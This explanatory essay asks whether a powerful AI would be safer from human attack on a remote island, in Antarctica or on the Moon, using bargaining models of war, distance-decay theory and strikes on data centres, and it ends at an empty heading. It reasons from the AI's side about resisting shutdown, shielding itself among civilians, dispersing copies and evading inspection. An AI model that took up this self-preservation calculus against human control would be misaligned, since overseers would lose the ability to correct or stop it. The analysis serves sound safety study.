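# Would an AI be safer from humans in a remote territory of its own, and would trade with humans protect it?

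## The question, and a way to reason about war between humans and an AI

Today's AI systems run in data centres that companies own, and the law treats the systems themselves as property. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI could do serious harm and how to prevent it, also consider a later stage in which an AI controls its own data centres, power plants and machines and has goals that clash with human ones. Humans and such a system could end up at war. One idea for keeping the peace is to separate them, with the AI governing itself on an island, in Antarctica or on the Moon, and perhaps selling resources to Earth. Here, a *remote AI* means a strong AI system with its own physical infrastructure far from where most humans live. The question is whether humans and a remote AI would be less likely to attack each other than if the AI were next to human cities, and whether trade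 would make the AI more secure or more exposed.

### The argument, and who has made it

Written out, the case for moving away looks something like this:

- Humans are a danger to a strong AI, because they can switch it off, retrain it or bomb the buildings it runs in.
- Distance makes all of that harder, and a border gives both sides a line to stay behind.
- Trade gives humans something to lose if they attack.
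- So an AI that settles far away, behind a border, and sells useful things to Earth will face less risk of attack than one that stays.

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that ordinary ownership makes humans a danger to an AI. A company that owns an AI whose goals overlap with its own by 40 percent would rather have one whose goals overlap by 80 percent, so it has a reason to switch off or reprogram the first. The AI then has a reason to resist, since it cannot reach its goal once it is off, and if it resists, governments may step in on the owner's side. In *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, Totschnig (2023) argues that writers on AI risk worried that an AI would carry out its instructions in some unforeseen way, but neglected the possibility that it would see humans as a threat to its existence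 and set out to eliminate them. On this view, efforts to control an AI could cause the catastrophe they are meant to prevent.

The remaining premises are less certain, and one can hold without the others. A distant AI may have no recognised border. An AI with a recognised border may depend on its neighbours for spare parts. An AI that makes everything it needs may have no reason to trade.

People have mostly raised the idea in passing on internet forums. In *AI and Planet Earth are incompatible*, a short post on LessWrong, where much early discussion of AI risk took place, archeon (2023) called the Moon a perfect match for AI because it has no water, weather, life or humans and very low gravity. The reasoning is mostly about building costs, but archeon also mentions that humans have weapons that could destroy the computing and power plants an AI needs. Readers gave the post a score of minus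 four, and one commenter objected that the Moon's temperature swings are bad for silicon. archeon agreed but still preferred that problem to Earth's water, weather and gravity.

Other forum writers propose moving AIs into space. One would put a superintelligence on a self-sustaining vessel in deep space, where no army could turn it into a weapon and where it could advise humans without ruling them. Another suggests moving data centres, mining and manufacturing off the planet, and showing AIs that they might lose less by building up slowly in space than by starting an uncertain fight on Earth. This second proposal is the most interesting because it appeals to the AI's self-interest and doesn't depend on its goodwill. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses a related argument, which he attributes to people who want AI development to go faster,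 that the solar system is so large that superintelligences will leave Earth alone. He rejects it because sparing Earth would still require them to give up something, even if only a little.

The most detailed treatment is a cartoon, "The Second Renaissance", part of the 2003 anthology *The Animatrix*, which tells how the world of the *Matrix* films came about. A household robot kills the owner who threatened it, and governments respond by trying to destroy every robot. The survivors found a nation in the desert, Zero One. It prospers, and its AI is used in consumer products all over the world. A fan guide, The Matrix 101, describes a vibrant trade with human nations. Human economies decline as industry concentrates in Zero One, and stock markets crash. The UN Security Council considers an embargo and a blockade. The machines send ambassadors to ask for admission to the United Nations. The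 human nations refuse, blockade the country and, in 2148, bombard it with nuclear weapons. The machines, which radiation does not harm, declare war and win.

The film shows a gap in the argument, though it isn't evidence about what causes wars. Zero One has a territory, a government and customers, and the attack still makes sense as a plot. But its desert is within easy reach of bombers, and no human state accepts the machines' claim to be a state. Trade is part of the reason for the attack, because the machines' success ruined their customers.

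### Whose safety, and how strong an AI

It matters whose safety is meant, because an arrangement can make the AI more secure while making humans less safe. A refuge is a likely example. If humans cannot reach an island with missiles, they probably cannot inspect it or switch off what is there either. Salib and Goldstein find a similar problem with legal rights. They consider giving AIs a basic right not to be arbitrarily shut down, and conclude that it would be roughly zero-sum, making the AI better off only by making humans worse off by about as much. They argue instead for rights to make contracts, hold property and sue, and they do so for the sake of human safety rather than the AI's wellbeing.

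Likewise, a war may harm one side more than the other. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton distinguishes conflict that is bad by the AIs' own standards from conflict that is bad by human standards. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human abilities.) A war that ruins a continent might do very little harm to an AI on the Moon. So if peace depends on both sides fearing the damage, a war must threaten damage that both would mind.

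How much this matters depends on how strong the AI is. Salib and Goldstein sort systems into three levels. Humans can reliably control a low-power system, however much its goals conflict with theirs. Their example is GPT-4, an older model that OpenAI could turn off at once. A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity if it chose to. Moderate power is the wide range in between, where an AI has some chance of resisting or escaping human control but would run a real risk by fighting. They place this range at roughly human-level ability, with wide uncertainty in both directions, and note that even a system less intelligent than a human can copy itself instantly and work around the clock.

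A low-power AI could hold a refuge only for as long as humans let it, and a high-power AI would not need one. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) compares the high-power case to humans stepping on ant-hills, because the stronger side's losses from fighting shrink towards nothing as the gap in power grows, and theories about strategy stop applying. At moderate power, each side could hurt the other and neither can be sure of winning, so a few thousand kilometres of ocean or a valuable export could affect the decision to fight.

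The levels describe capability, which depends on equipment as well as intelligence. An AI with its own power plants and factories is stronger than the same software on rented servers. So the move to a remote territory may itself raise a system from low to moderate power, or bring it closer to high power, which is one reason humans might object to the move before it happens.

### The bargaining model of war

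Both of Goldstein's papers draw on a theory of war that political scientists developed for states. Wars are costly, and both sides know this beforehand, yet they still fight. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that most accounts of war fail to address this puzzle. Whatever division of land or money a war would produce, the two sides could agree on it in advance and keep everything that the fighting would have destroyed. An explanation of war therefore has to show what prevented such an agreement, as well as why the two sides had reasons to fight.

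Goldstein illustrates the model with a numerical example. Two parties, A and B, are bargaining over a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes the pot, less a fraction *d* that the war destroys, and A wins with probability *p*. War is then worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. If the chances are even and war destroys 20 percent of the pot, each side can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting, so each prefers any share above 0.4 to war. B gets more than 0.4 whenever A gets less than 0.6, so any division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than war.

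(The paper misprints the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d). That is what war is worth to B, which is 0.4 in this example and would leave no range at all. The limit should be one minus that amount, or 0.6.)

The gap between the lower and upper limits always equals *d*, the share of the pot that war would destroy. Surprisingly, this means that a less destructive war leaves a narrower range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting. The odds of winning determine where that range lies. When A has only a 30 percent chance of winning, war is worth 0.24 to A and 0.56 to B, so both prefer deals that give A between 0.24 and 0.44.

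Peace in this model can still be bad for humans. Suppose the AI had a 90 percent chance of victory and the war would again destroy a fifth of the pot. A bargain would still exist, but it would leave humans with between 0.08 and 0.28 of the pot.

It also doesn't require either side to be content with the current split. Suppose the odds in a war are even and the AI already holds 0.7 of the pot. Humans hold 0.3 and would do better by fighting. But both sides would do better than in a war if the AI gave up enough to bring humans to 0.45, since the AI would keep 0.55 instead of the 0.4 it could expect from war.

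The model treats each side as a single rational player. Fearon sets aside wars in which leaders collect the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that "humans" and "AIs" may each be many actors. This simplification is easier to accept for a remote AI than for humans, because a single government could attack against the wishes of the rest.

One obstacle to a deal is an *information failure*, in which the two sides disagree so much about who would win that no deal satisfies both. Suppose the pot is worth 1, war would destroy a fifth of it, and each side thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning. Each then values war at 0.56 and won't accept less in a deal, so their minimum demands add up to 1.12, more than the pot holds. Mild optimism doesn't prevent a deal, because the two estimates have to add up to more than 125 percent before no deal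 is possible.

Goldstein expects the optimism about winning to be worse than mild. Nobody knows how to turn an AI's test scores into its odds in a war, and there are no earlier wars between humans and AIs to learn from. Some humans may never accept an AI as a bargaining partner, and will in effect treat their own victory as certain. Talking may not fix this, because each side has private information about its own strength, as Fearon stresses, and can gain better terms by exaggerating or concealing it. Each side therefore has good reason to discount what the other says.

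The other answer is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal would suit both sides but one cannot trust the other to keep it. This can cause a war even when both sides agree about their odds of winning. Goldstein worries mainly about growth, because an AI that expects to be stronger next year can renegotiate this year's deal. Powell (2006) likewise ties breakdowns in bargaining to large, rapid shifts in power. Fearon allows that a prize the two sides cannot divide could also prevent a deal, but finds this less convincing because they can usually compensate each other with something else.

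Goldstein also suggests giving AI systems a physical state, perhaps in Antarctica, but for a narrower purpose than the forum posts have. He wants a border that both sides could focus on, so that a conflict might stay limited. He doesn't claim that being in Antarctica would keep the AI out of range.

### When an attack pays

The bargaining model shows what both sides could gain from a deal, but it lumps together things that a remote territory would change separately. A cruder inequality, the *attack rule*, pulls them apart. Attacking pays when

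p × (S + F) > C + T

where *p* is the attacker's chance of success, *S* the value of what it would seize, *F* the future danger it would remove, *C* the cost of attacking and *T* the trade it would lose. Nobody has measured any of these for a war with an AI. The numbers that follow are inventions in arbitrary units, and they serve only to show which quantities push which way.

Take an AI whose data centres stand near human cities and which sells nothing to anyone. Humans have a 0.6 chance of disabling it. They would seize equipment and energy worth 20 and remove a future danger worth 40, at a cost of 30, and they would lose no trade:

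0.6 × (20 + 40) = 36, against 30 + 0 = 30

Attacking leaves humans better off by 6. Greed alone would not justify it, because if humans saw no future danger, the left side would be 0.6 × 20 = 12, far below the cost. Attacking stops being worthwhile once *F* falls below 30, so the case for it depends mostly on how much humans fear what the AI may do later. Much of *F* comes from the commitment problem, since humans would have much less to fear from an AI that could bind itself never to use its later strength against them.

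The same rule applies to the AI. *S* becomes what the AI could take from humans, *F* the danger that they will one day shut it down, and *T* the human supplies and customers it would lose. Salib and Goldstein argue that under present law the danger is large, because a misaligned AI (one with goals its makers did not want) already expects its owners to turn it off. In their model, each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. The AI's *p* and the humans' *p* need not sum to one, because much depends on who strikes first and at what. So one change can lower the humans' result and raise the AI's. A hardened base that reduces the humans' chance of success may also reduce the AI's losses from attacking, because retaliation would do it less harm.

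The rule needs a large caveat because its inequality only compares the expected benefits of war with its expected costs, and Fearon finds that comparison inadequate to explain war. When humans would gain by attacking, they have a credible threat, and its first use is to demand new terms. In the example, they gain 6 by attacking, so any concession worth more than 6 to them would be better than war. Inspections that lowered *F* from 40 to 25 would be enough, and the AI has good reason to agree because it faces a 60 percent chance of defeat. War follows only if no such deal holds. For one to hold, humans would have to believe that the AI will still admit the inspectors once it is stronger, and the AI would have to believe that the inspectors are not there to pick targets.

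## What distance does to the chance and cost of an attack

Distance affects two terms in the attack rule. Humans may find a remote AI harder to disable, which lowers *p*, the chance that an attack succeeds. But a strike on an empty coast will probably kill fewer people than a strike on a suburb, which lowers *C*, the cost of an attack, and makes attacking more attractive. People who recommend a refuge tend to overlook this second effect.

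### How strength falls with distance

The economist Kenneth Boulding gave the standard account of distance in war in *Conflict and Defense* (1962). A state is strongest at home, and the force it can apply shrinks as its troops and supplies have further to travel. Boulding called this decline the *loss-of-strength gradient* and summarized it as "the further, the weaker" (quoted in Pickering, 2012, *Proximity, maps and conflict*). *Risk Distance* (Demarest, Welch and Bartles, 2016) explains his simplest diagram, which shows two countries as points on a line. Each country's strength starts at some level at home and slopes down towards the other country.

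Here is a version with invented numbers. Country A has a strength of 10 at home and country B has 7. They are 9,000 km apart, and each loses 1 unit of strength for every 1,000 km it has to cover. At a point *x* thousand kilometres from A, A can apply 10 − x, and B can apply 7 − (9 − x), which simplifies to x − 2. The two are equal when

10 − x = x − 2, so x = 6

A and B can each apply a strength of 4 at a point 6,000 km from A and 3,000 km from B. A can apply more strength than B on A's side of that point but less on B's side, even though A is the stronger country.

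B's safety at home depends on how much of A's strength survives the trip. Over 9,000 km, A arrives with 1 unit against B's 7. At 2,000 km, it would arrive with 8 and could overpower B in its own capital, so B would not be what Boulding calls "unconditionally viable". With these numbers, B needs to be more than 3,000 km away to be safe. This is the best theoretical case for a refuge, because a weaker party can become safer by moving even if it cannot become stronger.

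Boulding knew that putting strength on a single scale would be hard, and by 1989, Pickering notes, he thought it "virtually impossible". The lines in his diagram show who would win at a given place, but they don't show whether there would be a war, since a country that is plainly outmatched may give in without a fight. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) describes a continuing dispute over whether equal or lopsided power is more likely to start a military confrontation, and argues that researchers misjudge relative power when they leave out the gradient. If equal power is more dangerous, an AI that moves from a hopeless position to an even one would get better terms from humans but might also be more likely to end up fighting them.

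### Oceans, missiles and networks

The political scientist John Mearsheimer argues in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that large bodies of water severely limit what armies can do, because a navy has to land troops on a hostile shore and then keep them supplied. He calls this "the stopping power of water" and uses it to explain why no great power has come to dominate the whole world. On this view, an island is a much better refuge than a desert at the same distance. Britain still managed to retake the Falkland Islands, roughly 13,000 km from home, in 1982, though it was fighting Argentina and not another great power.

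Mearsheimer's argument is about conquest, but humans who fear an AI only need to wreck its power supply, cooling or chips. In the attack rule, an attacker has to hold the ground to collect *S*, the value seized, but can remove *F*, the future danger, by destroying things from far away. An ocean therefore protects the AI's property from seizure much better than it protects the AI from destruction. In the earlier example, *F* was twice as large as *S*.

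Aircraft and missiles reduce the strength an attacker loses over distance. RAND's *Strength, Interest and New Technologies* (1968) examined how new techniques would change the ability to project strength to distant places, and Boulding came to think that distance mattered less than it once had. In the two-country example, suppose new weapons cut A's loss from 1 unit per 1,000 km to a quarter of a unit. A would then reach B, 9,000 km away, with 7.75 units against B's 7, and B would have to be more than 12,000 km away to be safe. If A lost only a tenth of a unit per 1,000 km, B would need to be more than 30,000 km away, but no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart. The Moon, about 384,000 km away, would still be far enough, at least until someone bases weapons in space.

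I think the gradient still exists, though it has flattened more for some weapons than for others. A long-range missile can cross an ocean, but cheap short-range drones cannot. An attacker may also have to strike many times if the AI repairs its equipment, and distance still makes a long campaign expensive.

The attacker's starting point also matters. Pickering recalls that American troops began moving from Japan to Korea the day after President Truman committed ground forces to the Korean War, so the distance from the United States to Korea was a poor guide to how soon they could fight. For a remote AI, the relevant distance is the one to the nearest hostile base. Humans can also build new bases, so an island that is remote this year could have an airfield next to it in five years.

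Distance gives almost no protection against cyberattacks. A hacker can reach a connected machine in Antarctica about as easily as one across the street. The AI could cut the cables and turn off the satellite links, but then it would have trouble trading with Earth.

### Do distant states fight less?

War is much more likely to break out between states that are close together. Bremer (1992), in *Dangerous Dyads*, looked at all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965 and tested whether the outbreak of war was associated with closeness, relative power, major-power status, alliances, democracy, economic development and militarisation. Closeness mattered most, according to Ray (2005) in *Constructing Multivariate Analyses (of Dangerous Dyads)*, ranking first when Bremer tested each feature alone and again in both of his combined models.

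The ranking is not firm. When Bremer added the presence of a dominant world power to his model in 1993, democracy overtook closeness as the most important factor for war. Ray complains that models of this kind contain so many variables that readers cannot tell which ones change the results. Still, Ray tabulates later studies that measured whether states were neighbours, and all but one found that neighbours were more prone to conflict. Most of those studies focused on militarised disputes, which include threats and displays of force, so they are weaker evidence about war itself.

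Pickering drew new maps for every year from 1946 to 2010, because borders move and older distance data had ignored this. He then compared the distances with records of war up to 2001. That gave him 553,274 observations, each of them one pair of states in one year, and in 294 of these the pair was at war, or about one in 1,900. Closer pairs were more likely to be at war on all five measures of distance he tried. His estimate for the gap between the nearest points of two states implies that each extra 1,000 km goes with a fall of about 27 percent in the odds of war. (That estimate doesn't adjust for anything else about the states.)

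The size of the effect depends heavily on how one measures distance. Pickering also compared close pairs of states (the 5th percentile) with distant ones (the 95th) for militarised disputes, including wars, from 1946 to 1998. Close pairs were a little under five times as likely to be in a dispute when distance was measured between nearest points, and about 33 times as likely when it was averaged over the two territories. So it would be unwise to apply any one of these numbers to an island full of data centres.

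A bigger problem is that researchers disagree about why closeness matters. Pickering sums up much of the literature in three explanations. States can fight only if they can reach each other, they quarrel more with close neighbours than with states farther away, and they worry more about a small problem nearby than a disaster far away. Another political scientist, John Vasquez, argues that neighbours fight mainly because they have land to dispute.

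If the explanation is reach, moving away helps an AI as long as the available weapons lose strength over the distance. If it is contact, moving helps much less, because an AI that sells services to every country is in contact with all of them wherever its machines are. The boil analogy suggests that humans might worry less about an AI they rarely see, though I wouldn't count on this if they thought it could kill them. If the explanation is disputed land, moving to a place nobody wants removes that cause, but the AI and humans may not have been fighting over land.

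These studies also don't show whether moving away makes a state safer, because they compare pairs of states that happen to be close or distant, and states almost never relocate. France has fought Germany more often than it has fought Paraguay, but we can't infer from this that France and Germany would have fought less if Germany had moved to South America. Perhaps the nearest historical case is the Chinese Nationalist government, which retreated to Taiwan in 1949 and remained in dispute with the Communists.

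### The AI's reach towards humans

Boulding's gradient applies to both sides, so distance would also make it harder for the AI to attack humans. Robots and drones based on an island would have to cross an ocean before they could hurt anyone. Humans would have more warning and less to fear, so *F* would fall and they would have less reason to attack early.

Goldstein doubts that this works. He writes that distance helps keep the peace between human powers on different continents, but that there is "no obvious analogy" in a conflict between AIs and humans. He has in mind AI systems that hold no territory of their own and fight largely by digital means. The analogy would partly hold for a remote AI with its own factories, because its machines would have to travel to attack. But a signal from the Moon reaches Earth in about 1.3 seconds, so an AI there could still attack networks, pay people to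 act for it or run copies of itself on rented servers on Earth.

Distance may weaken humans more than it weakens the AI. Humans would probably need physical force to destroy a well-defended remote site, and physical force loses at least some strength over distance, while the AI's most worrying methods might lose none. Pickering allows for this kind of imbalance between states, citing the observation that the holder of a good strategic position can reach its attackers more easily than they can reach it. Humans would therefore be reassured only if they could confirm that the AI had no copies or agents nearer to them, which is much harder than confirming that it has no landing craft.

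### Cities as a shield

Goldstein also points out that data centres may be in cities, where humans might have no obvious way to attack an AI without killing large numbers of civilians. He presents this as a danger because it makes a limited war harder to fight. But the nearby civilians also give humans a reason not to bomb the AI, and it would lose that protection if it moved to Antarctica.

I think the protection an AI gets from having people nearby is limited. It works against bombs, but humans can also disable a building in a city by cutting the electricity, shutting off the water or sending in police and engineers. The people nearby protect an AI only once it can already resist these gentler methods, though they may then protect it rather well.

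The best-known policy paper to recommend remote data centres, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), does so to make attacks on them less destructive. It is about rivalry between states, especially when one state races to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Other states would fear that the leading state might use the system to dominate them or might lose control of it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that these states will therefore threaten to sabotage the project, and that the threat should discourage anyone from racing. They call this arrangement *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

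They describe sabotage as a ladder that starts with spying and moves to covert interference, such as quietly degrading a training run. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, then physical attacks on the same targets. The top step is wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary because the lower steps would usually be enough.

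Their advice on location comes from the nuclear era, when the superpowers placed missile silos far from major cities. They want large data centres in remote areas so that an attack "would not put cities into the crossfire". In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney suggests, for readers who favour MAIM, remote sites away from critical infrastructure so that other states can sabotage them with less loss of life and less risk of escalation. Both proposals deliberately lower *C* in the attack rule. They may well be good for humans, but an AI that wanted to be safe from attack would not choose its location this way.

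Hendrycks and colleagues also don't expect remoteness to hide or protect anything. They say that satellites could easily observe a hypothetical American project in a desert compound, that it would be vulnerable to a pre-emptive attack, and that nobody can currently defend above-ground data centres against hypersonic missiles. Building a data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and push total spending into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Cooling a giant underground computer is difficult, expanding it later would be harder still, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction.

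Many of the replies dispute whether the threat would work. Delaney, using China and the United States for simplicity, breaks the argument into three claims: China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, China would then attack in a way that delays the United States by at least six months, and the United States would back down. He gives these claims probabilities of about 70, 60 and 60 percent, each assuming the earlier ones are true, so the chance that all three are true is about 25 percent. His reasons for doubt include China's fear of escalation and the possibility that the United States would carry on underground or spread its training over many sites.

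Iskander Rehman and colleagues objected that a state loses about as much by giving up a project as by having it sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the threat would still force a determined rival to spend money on protection, which would slow it down, and that refusing all demands for transparency would reveal the rival's intentions. They also reject the complaint that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation nuclear deterrence depends on, arguing that MAIM works by disabling a project before it succeeds.

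Rehman's objection seems stronger to me when the threat is against the AI itself. A state can survive abandoning an AI project, but an AI that expects humans to shut it down if it complies has little to lose by refusing, wherever it runs. So humans would have to offer it a way to comply and keep running.

### Attacks on data centres so far

On 1 March 2026, after joint American and Israeli attacks on Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* attributes to the Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, the claim that this was the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, meaning one of the very largest operators. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had chosen the Bahrain site because Amazon hosted American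 military work there. Amazon declined to comment.

Amazon builds each of its regions from several separate zones, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The Iranian strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates, and banks, payment firms and a ride-sharing company reported disruptions. According to the Associated Press' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), the zones in a region are within 100 km of each other, and their guards, fences and cameras are there to stop intruders. These measures do nothing against missiles, and the buildings are too large to hide easily.

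In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central site in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026), though this is one side's account in a war. The data centres in both countries were still offline by mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that some customers had lost their data for good.

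This evidence comes from ordinary commercial buildings, and an AI at war would presumably defend itself better. But it also bears on how well a city would protect an AI from attack. In March, Amazon described damage to structures and power supplies, and water damage from putting out fires. An attacker with accurate weapons can apparently hit a data centre without flattening the district around it, so the protection that Goldstein describes may be weaker than it sounds. It would be stronger if humans had to hit hundreds of sites and the power stations that also serve hospitals.

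The strikes also fit Boulding's gradient better than one might expect, given how far missiles can travel. Amazon has far more infrastructure in the United States, but Iran hit the company's sites across the Gulf, which Iranian drones could reach.

Dispersal limited the damage. Amazon has 39 regions around the world, and it told customers to move their work to unaffected ones. Dispersal protects in a different way than distance does, and an AI that gathered everything it owned on one faraway island would lose that protection because it would have no other region to move to. For survival alone, an AI might do better with a hundred ordinary buildings in thirty countries than with one fortress in Antarctica.

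### The example with a remote AI

Suppose the AI in the earlier example leaves the cities for an island, still sells nothing, and the combined prize (*S* + *F*) stays at 60. The distance cuts the humans' chance of success from 0.6 to 0.4. But no city is in the way any more, so the cost of attacking falls from 30 to 20:

0.4 × (20 + 40) = 24, against 20 + 0 = 20

Attacking still pays, by 4 instead of 6. The AI has crossed an ocean and humans would still gain by attacking it.

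Dividing both sides of the rule by *p* shows why. With no trade to lose, attacking is worthwhile when the prize is larger than C / p. This threshold was 30 / 0.6 = 50 near the cities and is 20 / 0.4 = 50 on the island. The move lowered both the chance of success and the cost by a third, so the threshold didn't change. Distance raises the threshold only when it cuts the chance of success by a larger proportion than it cuts the cost.

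That could easily go either way, as a few variations show. The prize is 60 in every row.

| Situation | p | C | Prize needed | Gain from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near cities | 0.6 | 30 | 50 | 6 |
| Remote island | 0.4 | 20 | 50 | 4 |
| Remote island that needs a long campaign | 0.4 | 28 | 70 | −4 |
| Remote island within easy missile range | 0.55 | 20 | about 36 | 13 |

An island within easy reach of missiles is the worst place on this list for the AI, because it loses the protection of being in a city and gains very little from the distance.

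Distance can also change what humans would gain by attacking. If the ocean stops them from seizing anything, *S* drops to zero and the left side falls to 0.4 × 40 = 16, so attacking is no longer worthwhile. If instead they fear the AI less because it can't reach them as easily, attacking stops being worthwhile once *F* falls below 30. Both results depend on *F* not rising after the move, and humans who can no longer see what the AI is building may become more afraid of it.

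When a war would destroy less, milder optimism is also enough to prevent a deal. If a war would destroy a fifth of the pot, a deal is possible as long as the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 125 percent. If a war over a remote site would destroy only a twentieth, that limit falls to about 105 percent, and two sides that each put their own chances at 53 percent would exceed it.

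## A territory of its own: borders and recognition by states

Borders often hold even when an army could easily cross them, because both governments know where the line is and each expects trouble if it crosses. So a territory of its own might help protect a remote AI even where distance does little. It might help more if governments recognised that territory as a state, but borders can hold between two sides that refuse to recognise each other, and recognised states still get attacked.

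### Why armies stop at the water's edge

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) argued that enemies who can barely talk to each other agree on limits to a war by settling on whatever stands out to both of them. Similarly, two people who have to divide $100 without communicating can both arrive at 50-50. A conspicuous line or rule of this kind is called a *focal point*.

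He thought that focal points matter even when the two sides can talk. In most negotiations, each side would concede a little more rather than lose the deal, and the other side knows it. A side that wants to stop conceding therefore needs a place where stopping looks natural. Someone who has demanded 60 percent can drop to 50 and stay there, but if they drop to 49, the other side will expect them to keep conceding. Troops who fall back to a river can make a stand there for the same reason.

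Schelling's most useful example here is the strait between Taiwan and mainland China. He writes that the line between the Nationalists and the Communists held partly because water helps the defender, but also because "an island is an integral unit and water is a conspicuous boundary." If the Nationalists had given up part of the island or kept part of the mainland, the new line would have had no obvious reason to be where it was. The record mostly fits this. The Nationalists also kept Kinmen, a small island just off the mainland coast. The Communists shelled it heavily in the 1950s but have never landed an army on Taiwan itself.

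By this standard, a whole island is a good site for a remote AI. A plot in the interior of Antarctica is worse, because the ice looks much the same everywhere and the border would exist only on maps. Such a border can still work, since the thirty-eighth parallel became a focal point in the Korean War. The Moon seems ideal only as long as human states have no bases there, because after that the AI would need a border across its surface.

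Either side could propose a border without the other's consent. Schelling imagines two parachutists who have to find each other after their plane fails. Before the failure, one of them remarked that he would head for the highest hill if he ever had to find someone down there. The other may hate climbing, but will go to the hill because it is the only suggestion either has heard. An AI could likewise announce that it will keep all its machines on one island and treat a landing there as war. Humans might reject the claim in public but still take it into account in their plans.

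### When limits hold

Goldstein applies this reasoning to a war between humans and AI. In a total war, each side tries to incapacitate the other completely. In a limited war, it may fight only to improve its position for a later settlement. He gives a table of payoffs, shown here with humans and the AI as the two players and the humans' payoff first:

| | AI fights a total war | AI fights a limited war |
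|---|---|---|
| Humans fight a total war | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| Humans fight a limited war | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Suppose humans think the AI will hold back with probability *q*. Their expected payoffs are then

limited war: 0.4q

total war: 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.2q

Holding back is better for humans when 0.4*q* is more than 0.1 + 0.2*q*, where *q* is the probability that the AI also holds back. That requires *q* to be above 0.5, and the same calculation applies to the AI. Both sides prefer a limited war, but each should go all out if it thinks the other is less than 50 percent likely to show restraint. A border could help by raising that expectation above 50 percent, even if it didn't physically stop any missiles.

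This depends on the payoff for waging total war against an opponent who holds back, which is 0.3 in the table. If it were 0.35, each side would need to be about 67 percent confident that the other would hold back before doing so itself. If it were 0.45, total war would be the better choice whatever the other side did, and no border could help. Salib and Goldstein's model of humans and AIs resembles this second case, since each side does best by attacking. So a border is less useful the more a surprise attack could disable the other side.

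A less destructive war also leaves less room for a deal to avoid it. In the table, total war leaves the two sides with 0.2 of the pot between them, and limited war leaves 0.8. If both sides were certain of winning a total war, each would value it at only 0.2, so they could still make a deal. With the same certainty before a limited war, they would each demand 0.8, and no deal could satisfy both.

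A border that makes war less terrible can therefore make it more likely. During the Cold War, Schelling similarly suggested that the Soviet Union might refuse to discuss limits on a future war because the United States would be more cautious if it couldn't count on those limits.

### What an AI without land cannot offer

Limits in war usually depend on some symmetry between the sides. One side spares the other's cities because it wants its own to be spared. Goldstein argues that an AI spread across servers in human countries has no cities or territory of its own to protect. It may have no civilians either, because any copy of a general-purpose system could join the fighting. Humans would then have nothing comparable to offer in return for the safety of their own civilians. Agreeing to avoid biological weapons is also harder when germs can harm humans but not the AI.

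His proposed AI state, which humans would create voluntarily in a place "such as Antarctica", is meant to supply the missing territory.

A remote AI with its own power plants already has part of the missing symmetry, because it and humans could leave each other's generators alone. But a limited war also needs somewhere to happen. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), a blog post of extracts from Schelling's later book on the use of force, includes his account of the restraint on both sides in Korea. The United States did not bomb China, and its enemies did not bomb American bases in Japan. They could fight hard inside Korea because it was neither side's homeland. If an AI has only one island, any attack on its land is an attack on its homeland. That leaves satellites, undersea cables and ships as possible targets in a limited war,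 but both sides might find those too important to lose.

Goldstein also mentions "price lists", an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard. The two sides would publish the penalty for each hostile act, perhaps by matching every human city to a cluster of the AI's computers. Szilard's *On the Possibility of a Pax Russo-Americana in a Stable Atomic Stalemate* (1958) describes a case in which the United States is about to use atomic weapons against Russian forces in Turkey. Russia names ten American cities and says it will demolish one of them if the United States does so. It says it will give the chosen city four weeks to evacuate and will tolerate the loss of one Russian city of equal size in return.

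The United States might threaten to destroy two cities for every one it lost. Szilard thought Russia could ignore this threat, because if one side insisted on two for one and the other on one for one, the exchange would continue until no cities were left. One for one is a focal point, just as a 50-50 split is.

In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling (1966) remarked that Szilard liked to put his ideas "in shockingly pure form". In her introduction to a later edition, Anne-Marie Slaughter writes that Schelling disagreed with the scheme, and that posting such a list would erode the humanity that it was essential to preserve.

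Szilard's version suits an AI surprisingly well because evacuation means the losses are in property rather than lives, and an AI has property to lose. The exchange rate would be hard to set. An AI with five large sites could not trade one for one with a species that has hundreds of large cities, but if it kept copies of its software elsewhere, losing a site might cost it only money. The four-week warning is also a problem because it gives the AI time to move its most important hardware or attack first.

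### Disputed land, useful land and leaking borders

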